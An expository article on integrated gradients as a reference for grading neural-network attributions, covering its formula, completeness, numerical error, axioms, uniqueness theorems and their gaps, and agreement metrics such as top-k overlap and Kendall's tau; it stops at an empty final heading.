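# Integrated gradients as a reference for judging explanations of neural networks

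## How integrated gradients works and what it means to use it as a reference

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining single outputs of a neural network. It divides the output among the parts of the input, giving each pixel of a photograph or word of a sentence a number for its share. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method, and free software libraries now include it. People usually use IG to inspect a model, but some researchers also use it to grade other explanations, rating an explanation higher the closer it is to IG's for the same input. A medical review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), calls IG a widely recognized benchmark for this purpose. Whether IG is a good reference depends largely on what it calculates.

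### One score per feature

Here, a neural network is a function $F$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns one number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a fireboat. Each $x_i$ is a feature, such as the brightness of a pixel or one coordinate of the vector that represents a word. An attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. The score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

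Saying that a pixel or word contributed to a network's output requires a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues start from the way people assign blame, which is to imagine the outcome without the thing being blamed. A network cannot run with a pixel missing, because every input position must hold a number, so the analyst picks a second input, the baseline $x'$, to represent absence. The 2017 paper uses an all-black image for photographs and vectors of zeros for text, and people still argue about those choices.

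The obvious first attempt at a score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves a tiny bit. In a linear model, practitioners already multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what drove a prediction, and the gradient is the closest thing a deep network has to a coefficient. Sundararajan and colleagues show it failing on a network with a single feature:

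$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Only $x$ changed, so $x$ should get all the credit. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so both the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input are 0 there.

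The outputs of large networks level off in much the same way. A tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, fades in a photograph of a fireboat from black and records an image classifier's output as the image brightens. The probability the classifier assigns to "fireboat" rises early, mostly levels off about 60% of the way to the full image, and ends near 40%. Gradients computed at the full image reflect the level part and don't capture most of the rise.

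### Adding up gradients along a line

IG gets round this by collecting gradients over the whole stretch between baseline and input. The score for feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a point on the straight line from the baseline, at $\alpha = 0$, to the input, at $\alpha = 1$. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is black, the point at $\alpha = 0.5$ is the same photograph at half brightness. The fraction is the gradient for feature $i$ at that point, and the integral averages it over the line. The factor in front, $x_i - x'_i$, is how much the feature changes from baseline to input, so a feature with the same value in both always scores exactly 0. Multiplying the average gradient by this change gives a score in units of the model's output.

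In the one-feature example, the distance is 2 and the point on the line is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the line, where $2\alpha$ is below 1, and 0 over the second half. Its average is therefore 1/2, so the score is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which equals the full rise in the output.

### Why the scores add up

IG accounts for the full change in output with any number of features:

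$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus in a few lines. Write $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output as the input slides along the line. Every feature moves at once, each at its own constant speed $x_i - x'_i$, so the chain rule, as *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) sets it out, gives

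$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. On the right, each term of the sum becomes the IG score of one feature. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that $F$ be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere, which covers networks made of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling operations.

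The theorem also holds along curved paths, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) applies it to paths that follow causal relations among the features. Completeness alone therefore does not single out the straight line. It also does not single out IG among attribution methods, and the 2017 paper relies on further axioms for that.

If the output at the baseline is close to zero, completeness means that the IG scores add up to approximately the prediction, so each score can be read as a share of it. Raw gradients can't be read this way. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, they reported that IG attributed 46% of the prediction score to pairs of bonded atoms and −3% to all other pairs.

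### From the integral to a sum

For most networks nobody can solve the integral on paper. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, blame the nonlinear activations and normalization steps in standard networks that work on graphs. Software therefore replaces the integral with a sum. The 2017 version cuts the line into $m$ equal steps, takes the gradient at the end of each step, and averages:

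$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the one-feature example, a sum with 4 steps gives only half the true value of 1. It uses the gradients at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and only the first of these points lies on the slope (taking the gradient at the kink, $x = 1$, as 0), so the score is $2 \times 1/4 = 0.5$. The score is 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.98 with 100, and for any even number of steps $m$ it falls short by $2/m$. The error also depends on where the points are placed. If the four points are at the middle of their steps, two of them lie on the slope and the score is exactly 1.

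Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps were enough to bring the approximation within 5%. (The toy function needs 40, if the number of steps is even.) For a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the scores roughly add up to the difference in output and to take more steps if they do not. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) uses a derivation to explain why some networks need more steps than others. The error from each step grows with the square of the step's length and with how fast the gradient is changing there. With equal steps, doubling their number roughly halves the total error, and a network whose gradient changes quickly needs more of them.

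Others have used many more steps. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which presents a benchmark built on computer-drawn scenes, used 300 steps per image, then 1,000, and so on up to 30,000, until the relative error fell below 1%. It excluded images that never reached that threshold. The TensorFlow tutorial also warns that an accurate answer can take thousands of steps.

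The defaults in everyday software are low compared with those figures. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* routine, for the PyTorch library, takes 50 steps unless the user changes the setting. Its 50 steps are more accurate than 50 of the 2017 paper's because it replaces the plain sum with Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which chooses and weights the points so that the result is exact for polynomials up to a certain degree. But it reports the completeness gap, which it calls the "convergence delta", only on request, so someone who runs IG with the defaults and passes the result on as a reference may never learn how large the gap was.

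Feng and colleagues remove the numerical integration error by building the network entirely from polynomial operations, so that the gradient along the line is a polynomial of known degree. With $L$ polynomial blocks, $2^{L-1}$ points give the exact integral up to rounding, so three blocks need four points. This does not help with a network already trained with ReLUs.

### A correct total with wrong scores

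The check that the scores add up is a check on their sum, and errors in individual scores can cancel. Add a second feature to the toy function:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2$$

With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 2), the output rises from 0 to 3, and the exact IG scores are 1 and 2. The 2017 sum with 4 steps gives 0.5 and 2.5. These also add up to 3, so the completeness check passes with a gap of zero, even though the first score is half what it should be and the second feature appears five times as important as the first, when it is only twice as important. The errors cancel for every even number of steps $m$, because the sum makes the first score too low by $2/m$ and the second too high by the same amount.

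Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, give the same warning about cancelling errors, and also found that the ranking of words can be stable while their scores are still inaccurate. They used a variant of IG that averages over many baselines to explain a question-answering model's uncertainty. On four synthetic test cases, drawing more samples left the ranking almost unchanged, with a median rank correlation above 0.99. But the scores still changed by about 16%, and their sum missed the true difference by a median of 0.065, against a tolerance of 0.01.

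How quickly the total and the individual scores settle varies from case to case. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting graph-based models of the Earth system, tested IG on a forecast of Hurricane Laura. The attributions had more or less settled at 4 steps, while the completeness gap still varied a lot. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) used a related method that scores routes through a network instead of input features, and there the total settled first. It was already within 1% at 8 steps, where the test began. At 64 steps, the overlap between an image's list of top routes and its list at 512 steps exceeded 0.9 for the vast majority of 1,012 images. A careful user would check the total and then rerun the calculation with more steps to see whether each score changes.

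The two checks together can still miss one kind of mistake. In another of Achara and colleagues' tests, the input was a question that included a decisive test result, and the baseline was the same question without it. Supplying the result lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. To run IG, though, they had to trim and pad the baseline to the length of the input, and uncertainty was then 0.003 higher for the input than for the altered baseline. The IG scores added up almost exactly to 0.003, so they accounted for a difference created by the trimming and padding instead of the original drop of 0.479.

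### Reference explanations and ground truth

Suppose a researcher has computed integrated gradients accurately and wants to grade other explanations against the result. An *explanation sample* is the explanation that one method gives for one input, and it is the item being scored. It might be an attribution that takes less compute, or a list of influential words that a language model produces about its own answer. The *reference explanation* is the one the researcher scores it against. An agreement score measures how close the two are, for example by the share of the top ten features that both lists contain.

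A reference explanation counts as *ground truth* only if people know it is correct because they know the model's decision rule. An explanation doesn't qualify just because a respected method produced it. The literature uses the term more loosely. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) applies the label "ground-truth based" to any metric that compares explanations with reference annotations, even if researchers inferred those annotations from a proxy. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the more careful term "pseudo-ground truth" for model explanations built around the word that an attribution method found most influential in each text, because fully faithful explanations are unavailable.

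Real ground truth exists for small models whose rule is known, and *XAI-Units* (2025) provides a collection of them with their correct scores. But even those scores are relative to a baseline, which is zero by default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this dependence with a model that multiplies its two inputs, both equal to 1. IG gives each feature 1/2 from the baseline (0, 0), but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 from the baseline (1, 0). The rule is known and neither answer contains numerical error, so the scores differ only because of the baseline.

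The remaining two terms are *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

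In the 2017 paper's heat maps, IG highlights the object in a photograph much more cleanly than gradients do. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it a severe case of confirmation bias to take such pictures as evidence that the method is sound. Sundararajan and colleagues rested their case on axioms rather than on the pictures, because they could think of no empirical test that would distinguish errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or side effects of altering the input.

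A model's reasoning still cannot be observed directly, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as something researchers can assess only through proxies, whose results can differ between tasks and models. Agreement with IG is one such proxy. A high agreement score shows that an explanation resembles the IG attribution computed from a particular baseline, along a straight line, with some number of steps. To read it as a score for faithfulness, a researcher also has to assume that this IG attribution is faithful to this model on this input. Completeness does not justify that assumption because, as *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) points out, IG's guarantees hold for whatever baseline and path the user has chosen and do not show whether the choice was a good one.

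## The view that its axioms make integrated gradients the standard

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms after finding fault with the tests that other researchers used. One test randomly changes the brightness of the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the model's output drops. A large drop counts in favour of the scores, but the output could drop merely because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data. Another test measures how much of the total score falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. The model may also use the surroundings, though. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG also highlighted part of the leaf. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that would show whether a bad result came from the altered data, the model or the attribution method.

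A proof avoids this problem because a method that satisfies an axiom does so on every network and input the proof covers. Sarpong and Commey give this as a reason to compare methods by their axioms, since a theorem about a method holds across benchmarks. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, trace the theoretical appeal of IG to three claims: IG satisfies a list of desirable axioms, other methods break at least one of them, and only methods of the same general form as IG can satisfy them. The 2017 paper adds that IG is the only symmetric method of that form. If all this is right, any method that disagrees with IG must have a provable defect, and IG is the obvious reference.

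### The axioms and the methods that break them

*Sensitivity (a)* requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Gradients fail on the one-feature toy function, where they give $x$ a score of 0 although the output has changed. IG satisfies the axiom because unchanged features score 0 and the scores add up to the change in output, so the score of the one changed feature equals the whole change.

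Guided backpropagation fails as well. It sends a signal back from the output to the features, much as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but it drops the signal at any ReLU where the signal is negative. Sundararajan and colleagues test it on a small network:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

With $x_1$ at 3, the output falls from 2 to 0 as $x_2$ rises from 0 to 2. But guided backpropagation gives $x_2$ a score of 0 on every input, because the signal passed back toward $x_2$ is never positive. Methods that fit a simple model to the network near the input, such as LIME, are not guaranteed to give $x_2$ a nonzero score either, because the whole neighbourhood may lie on a flat part of the function.

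*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks get the same attributions if they give the same output on every input. For example, a network that computes $x + x$ must get the same attributions as one that computes $2x$. This is desirable because training can reach different weights for the same function, depending on the initial weights, and an explanation of the function should not depend on which weights training reached.

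DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) break this axiom. Both pass the output back through the network layer by layer, and both get around flat regions by using large steps instead of gradients. Where a gradient gives the slope at one point, DeepLIFT uses a ratio: the total change in a unit's output between baseline and input, divided by the total change in what goes into it. The 2017 paper compares $f$ with a second network:

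$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The insides of the two networks differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and there both output 0, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the methods give these scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$:

| Method | Scores on $f$ | Scores on $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
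| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

DeepLIFT multiplies contributions by the ratio of a ReLU's change in output to its change in input. In $f$, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1/2, so the change of 3 in $x_1$ contributes 1.5. In $g$, the inner ReLU turns the change of 3 into a change of 2. The outer ReLU's ratio is 1, so DeepLIFT attributes the full 2 to $x_1$.

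Gradients do not have this trouble because of the chain rule: multiplying the local slopes through a network gives the derivative of the whole function, however the network arranges its steps. Ratios of large changes lack this property in general. The 2017 paper illustrates the failure with a single chain, in which the output $F$ depends on $h$ and $h$ depends on $x$. That illustration is mistaken, because in a single chain the intermediate change cancels:

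$$\frac{\Delta F}{\Delta h} \cdot \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta x} = \frac{\Delta F}{\Delta x}$$

The failure needs at least two features that meet inside the network, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do in $f$ and $g$.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) say that Deep SHAP, which also works layer by layer, has the same weakness. They take the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with every feature going from 0 to 1. If the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

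The other axioms are simpler. *Sensitivity (b)*, also called dummy, requires a score of 0 for any feature that the function does not depend on, such as $x_2$ in $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2$. Sundararajan and Najmi found that one common definition of SHAP violates this axiom because it fills in missing features from the training data. In their example, the model outputs $y^2$ and ignores $x$. Nearly all the data have small values of both features, but one rare case has $x = y = 5$. For that case, the method divides the difference between the model's output and its average output equally between the two features, so $x$ and $y$ each get a score of 11.25.

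*Linearity* requires that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. If a word scores 0.4 in one network and 0.2 in another, it must score 0.3 in a model that averages their outputs. *Symmetry preservation* requires equal scores for two features if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For example, in $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$, the two features must get equal scores if both are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input.

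IG satisfies all of these. Its scores depend only on the function's gradients, which are the same for equivalent networks and zero for unused features. Integration is linear, so IG satisfies linearity. Two interchangeable features that have equal values all along the straight line also have equal gradients there, so they get equal scores.

People who design new methods still use the axioms as a checklist. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) presents them as a way to sanity-check an implementation. *Causal Integrated Gradients* goes through them one at a time and proves all but one, which its method does not satisfy.

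### From sharing costs to a uniqueness claim

To argue that IG is the only suitable method, Sundararajan and colleagues drew on economics, which studies the same problem as cost sharing. Several parties order amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a service, the total cost is $F(x)$, and each party has to pay a share. The parties correspond to the features, the cost function to the model, and the case where nobody orders anything to the baseline. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games* contains a rule for such problems. For a smooth cost function, the rule has exactly the same formula as IG.

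The rule extends Shapley's work on games in which each player is either in or out. Players join one at a time in random order, and each receives the average change it causes by joining, called its Shapley value. A pixel can also be partly on, and Sundararajan and Najmi explain how to extend the method to this case. They divide each feature's change into many small steps, treat each step as a separate player, and compute the Shapley values. With thousands of steps in random order, all features rise at nearly the same pace, so the path from baseline to input approaches a straight line. If the function is smooth, each feature's share approaches its IG score.

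Other routes are possible, and each gives its own attribution. If $\gamma(\alpha)$ is a path from the baseline to the input, feature $i$ gets

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods, all of which satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and sensitivity (b). They argue that integrated gradients is unique by claiming first that no other methods satisfy all four axioms, and then that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

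The claim about path methods comes from a theorem in Eric Friedman's 2004 paper on cost sharing. The 2017 paper cites the theorem without a new proof, on the grounds that cost sharing is mathematically the same problem as attribution with a baseline of zero.

The 2017 paper does give a proof of its claim about the straight line, and a product illustrates the idea. Take $F = x_1 x_2$, with both features going from 0 to 1. The features are interchangeable, so each should get a score of 1/2. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) points out that the score of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. Both are 1/2 on the straight line, but on the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$, $x_1$ gets 1/3 and $x_2$ gets 2/3. This is because the gradient for each feature in a product is the value of the other, so $x_2$, which lags behind on this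 curve, has the larger gradient. The proof in the 2017 paper takes any path on which one feature runs ahead of another for a while and constructs a symmetric function that behaves like a product during that stretch and is constant before and after, so that the two scores differ.

### A rival that satisfies the same axioms

The 2017 paper names another method, Shapley-Shubik, that satisfies every axiom on the list but gives different attributions from IG. This method, also from cost sharing, switches features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. Each order is a path along the edges of the box between baseline and input, so the method averages over many paths, while the claim about the straight line covers only methods that use a single path.

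The paper's example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line between them, $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ at every point after the start, so the minimum equals $x_1$ and the gradient for $x_2$ is zero. IG therefore gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Shapley-Shubik switches each variable in turn from its baseline value to its input value, and averages the scores over both orders. If $x_1$ is switched first, the minimum stays at 0 until $x_2$ is switched, so $x_2$ scores 1 and $x_1$ scores 0. The opposite order reverses these scores, so each variable averages 1/2.

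Either answer is defensible. Since $x_1$ is the bottleneck, a slightly larger $x_2$ would change nothing, but neither feature could have raised the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

They prefer IG mainly for practical reasons. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and $10{,}000!$ orders in which to switch them, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Switching them one by one also produces images that are part photograph and part black, and they suspect that such inputs distort the scores. These are good reasons to compute IG, but they don't show that its answer is the correct one.

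Not all further axioms favour IG. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss demand monotonicity, which requires that if a function never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature does not lower its score. Shapley-Shubik satisfies this axiom, but IG violates it on the same minimum function. If $x_1$ rises from 1 to 4 while $x_2$ stays at 3, the output rises from 1 to 3. But $x_2$ is now the smaller value along the line, so IG's score for $x_1$ drops from 1 to 0, while the Shapley-Shubik score rises from 1/2 to 3/2.

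### Gaps in the proof

Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the 2017 paper's claim about path methods is false as stated. Friedman's theorem is about costs, and it assumes that ordering more never lowers the total, that ordering nothing costs nothing, that the cost function has a continuous gradient, and that nobody pays a negative share. But a neural network's output can fall when a feature rises, ReLU networks don't have continuous gradients, and attributions need negative scores to account for decreases.

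The theorem also covers only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, and averages over such paths. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with a path that does reverse. The function is again $F = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and then to (1, 0). The output doesn't change on the first leg, because $x_1$ is 0. On the second leg, $x_1$ raises the output by 1, and on the third, $x_2$ lowers it by 1, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores −1.

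This attribution satisfies completeness, since the scores add up to 0 and the output is 0 at both ends. As a path method, it also satisfies linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. Yet no average over monotone paths can produce it, because the product never falls as its features rise from 0, so a monotone path can't give a negative score. IG gives both features 0, which seems far more sensible for an input where neither $x_2$ nor the output has changed, but the four axioms do not rule out the detour. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether a method that uses no paths could also satisfy them.

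Their repair is an extra axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values to their input values, no feature may get a negative score. The detour breaks this rule. Only averages over monotone paths satisfy the new axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b). The proof adds a steep linear function to the model so that the sum never decreases, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and uses linearity to subtract the added part. It covers functions with continuous gradients, and an extension covers networks with ReLU and max operations if almost none of the paths runs along a kink for any length. Shapley-Shubik is also an average over monotone paths, so the repaired theorem allows it as well as IG.

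The claim about the straight line also has a gap. Lerma and Lucas showed that IG is not the only path method that preserves symmetry. The symmetry axiom restricts a path only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value, so it places no restriction on the path from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 3). A method can therefore take a straight line to (1, 1) and a curve to (1, 3) without breaking the axiom. Lerma and Lucas admit that their counterexample is artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines without some justification.

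Lerma and Lucas also corrected the conditions for completeness. The 2017 paper assumed a continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets that condition and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so its IG score would be 0 instead of the 1 that completeness requires. Lerma and Lucas require a limit on how steep the function can get, which common networks satisfy, and a gradient at almost every point of the path. The second requirement can fail in ordinary cases. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient where its inputs are equal, so IG is undefined on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which consists entirely of such points.

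### Four repaired theorems

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025) re-establishes the uniqueness claim with four theorems, which differ in the properties they assume and the functions they cover. These functions include analytic functions, which are very smooth and match their own Taylor series near every point. Networks built from sigmoid or tanh units are analytic.

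| Properties that single out IG | Competing methods | Functions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance | Methods that use one monotone path | Analytic functions, and networks with ReLU or max wherever IG exists |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality | All methods that use a baseline | The same |
| Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b) and symmetric monotonicity | All methods that use a baseline | Analytic functions; the ReLU and max networks too, with non-decreasing positivity or a stronger form of symmetric monotonicity |
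| A fixed rule for products of powers, and continuity under Taylor approximation | All methods that use a baseline | Analytic functions |

*Affine scale invariance* means that scores should stay the same when units change, for example when someone converts both the data and the model from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. Rescaling can turn any baseline and input that differ in every feature into (0, 0, …) and (1, 1, …), so a path method whose scores don't depend on units must use the same path shape for all such pairs. Symmetry requires a straight line between (0, 0, …) and (1, 1, …), so the path must be straight in the other cases too. *Interpretability*, a forum post defending IG, makes a similar argument. It starts from Friedman's theorem and derives the straight line by requiring consistency under changes of coordinates.

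*Proportionality* applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Each score must then be proportional to the feature's value. Sundararajan and Najmi had already used this axiom to characterize IG, in an argument that Lundstrom and colleagues also found faulty. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the axiom with $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input (5, 1), where the output is 216. IG divides the output into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley-Shubik gives 170 and 46.

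The same numbers illustrate *symmetric monotonicity*, which compares scores per unit of change. If the output is at least as sensitive to one feature as to another at every point between baseline and input, the first feature's score per unit must be at least as high. The cube of a sum is always equally sensitive to both features, so their scores per unit must be equal. IG gives both features 36 per unit, but Shapley-Shubik violates this requirement by giving 34 to $x_1$ and 46 to $x_2$.

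The fourth theorem starts from products of powers, such as $x_1^{100} x_2$ with a baseline of zero. Shapley-Shubik splits this function's output equally between the two features. IG splits it 100 to 1, in proportion to the exponents, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider more equitable. A second condition extends this rule to every analytic function by requiring that the scores for a Taylor approximation approach the scores for the function as the approximation approaches the function. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show separately that if one replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve and makes the curve steadily sharper, the IG scores converge to those of the original network, as long as the line from the baseline to the input runs almost entirely through places where the network is smooth.

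### What uniqueness amounts to

Only the theorem about single paths still relies on the symmetry axiom from 2017. It excludes Shapley-Shubik by not allowing averages of paths, while the other three theorems exclude it with less familiar axioms. These are harder to insist on than a score of 0 for an unused feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that one of them, proportionality, looks more natural for money than for machine learning. If investors pool their dollars, paying them in proportion to their stakes is fair, but a pixel's brightness and a patient's age are not amounts of the same thing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the less familiar axioms as a guide to when IG is preferable. They think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best, partly because no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

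How much this matters depends on the model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that on a smooth model, any method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity equals the gradient times the input plus a remainder, and bounds the remainder using the model's curvature. On a nearly linear model, IG and Shapley-Shubik therefore almost agree, and either could serve as the reference. On a more curved model, methods that satisfy these axioms can differ more, so the choice between them depends more on a further condition such as proportionality.

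Three of the four theorems begin with every method that compares an input with a baseline and derive the straight line from the axioms. Sarpong and Commey's claim that each characterization of IG fixes the path and the class of methods in advance is therefore too strong for these three. The claim fits *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) better. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* proves uniqueness for a given path and treats the choice of path as a separate problem.

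All four theorems take the baseline as given, so they support IG with a black baseline and IG with a white one equally, even where the two attributions disagree. For a fixed baseline and a model in a class the theorems cover, any method that ever differs from IG must violate at least one condition in each row of the table. Whether that is a fault depends on the condition. A researcher who thinks that $x_1$ and $x_2$ deserve equal credit for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ can reject proportionality and symmetric monotonicity and keep Shapley-Shubik without contradicting any of the theorems.

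## The view that agreement with integrated gradients is a usable test

A researcher can doubt that IG is the one correct attribution and still use it to check other explanations, because a true explanation to compare them with is rarely available. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) calls the ground truth for language models inaccessible, and most other trained networks have the same problem. Human annotations are another possible reference, but they would show how people reason about the text, whereas IG at least depends on the model's own gradients.

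IG also takes much less computation than its closest alternative, Shapley value sampling. Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021), in *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, count the passes through the network that each method needs to explain one output. With 20 steps, IG needs 40 passes, one forward and one backward per step. For a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), estimating Shapley values from 20 random orders of the tokens needs 10,240.

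If a method uses the same baseline as IG, a large gap between their results also means that the method breaks some condition of the uniqueness theorems, and a researcher can look for which one. If a new method assigns almost no attribution to the word that IG ranks first, it makes sense to find out why before relying on the new method. For this test to work, IG only has to be close to the truth often enough, on the kind of model in question, that a large gap is a warning sign.

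How much of this defence researchers need depends on why they are making the comparison. Some want the IG scores themselves and have a faster way to get them. Others want to know how the model reached its output and use IG as a substitute for the true answer. A third group trains a model to match IG scores, hoping to improve the model.

### Agreement scores

*Top-k overlap* is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features in one attribution that are also among the $k$ highest in the other. It ignores the order within the top $k$ and everything below it.

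*Kendall's tau* uses only the order. It takes every pair of features and counts the pairs that both attributions put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($D$). With $n$ features and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

*Pearson correlation* uses the sizes of the scores. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two scores of feature $i$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages,

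$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

Both tau and Pearson correlation run from −1 to 1. Suppose a text has five tokens, with these scores:

| Token | IG | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Tokens 1 and 2 are the top two in both columns, so the top-2 overlap is 1.0. The two columns order six of the ten pairs the same way and four the opposite way, so tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. The Pearson correlation is 0.1116/0.1552, or about 0.72. Depending on the measure, the same candidate is a perfect match, a poor one or a fairly good one. The overlap also depends on $k$, and is 0 for $k = 1$ and 2/3 for $k = 3$.

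Three of the four reversed pairs are among the last three tokens, which together account for only a fifth of the total score. Tau gives each of these reversals the same weight as the one at the top. Someone who only looks at the highlighted words may not care about these three reversals, and a small numerical error in the integral could produce them.

The scores also have different chance levels. For two random rankings of five tokens, the top-two overlap averages 0.4, while tau and Pearson correlation average 0. An overlap of 0.4 would therefore be no evidence of agreement.

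### Faster ways to get the same scores

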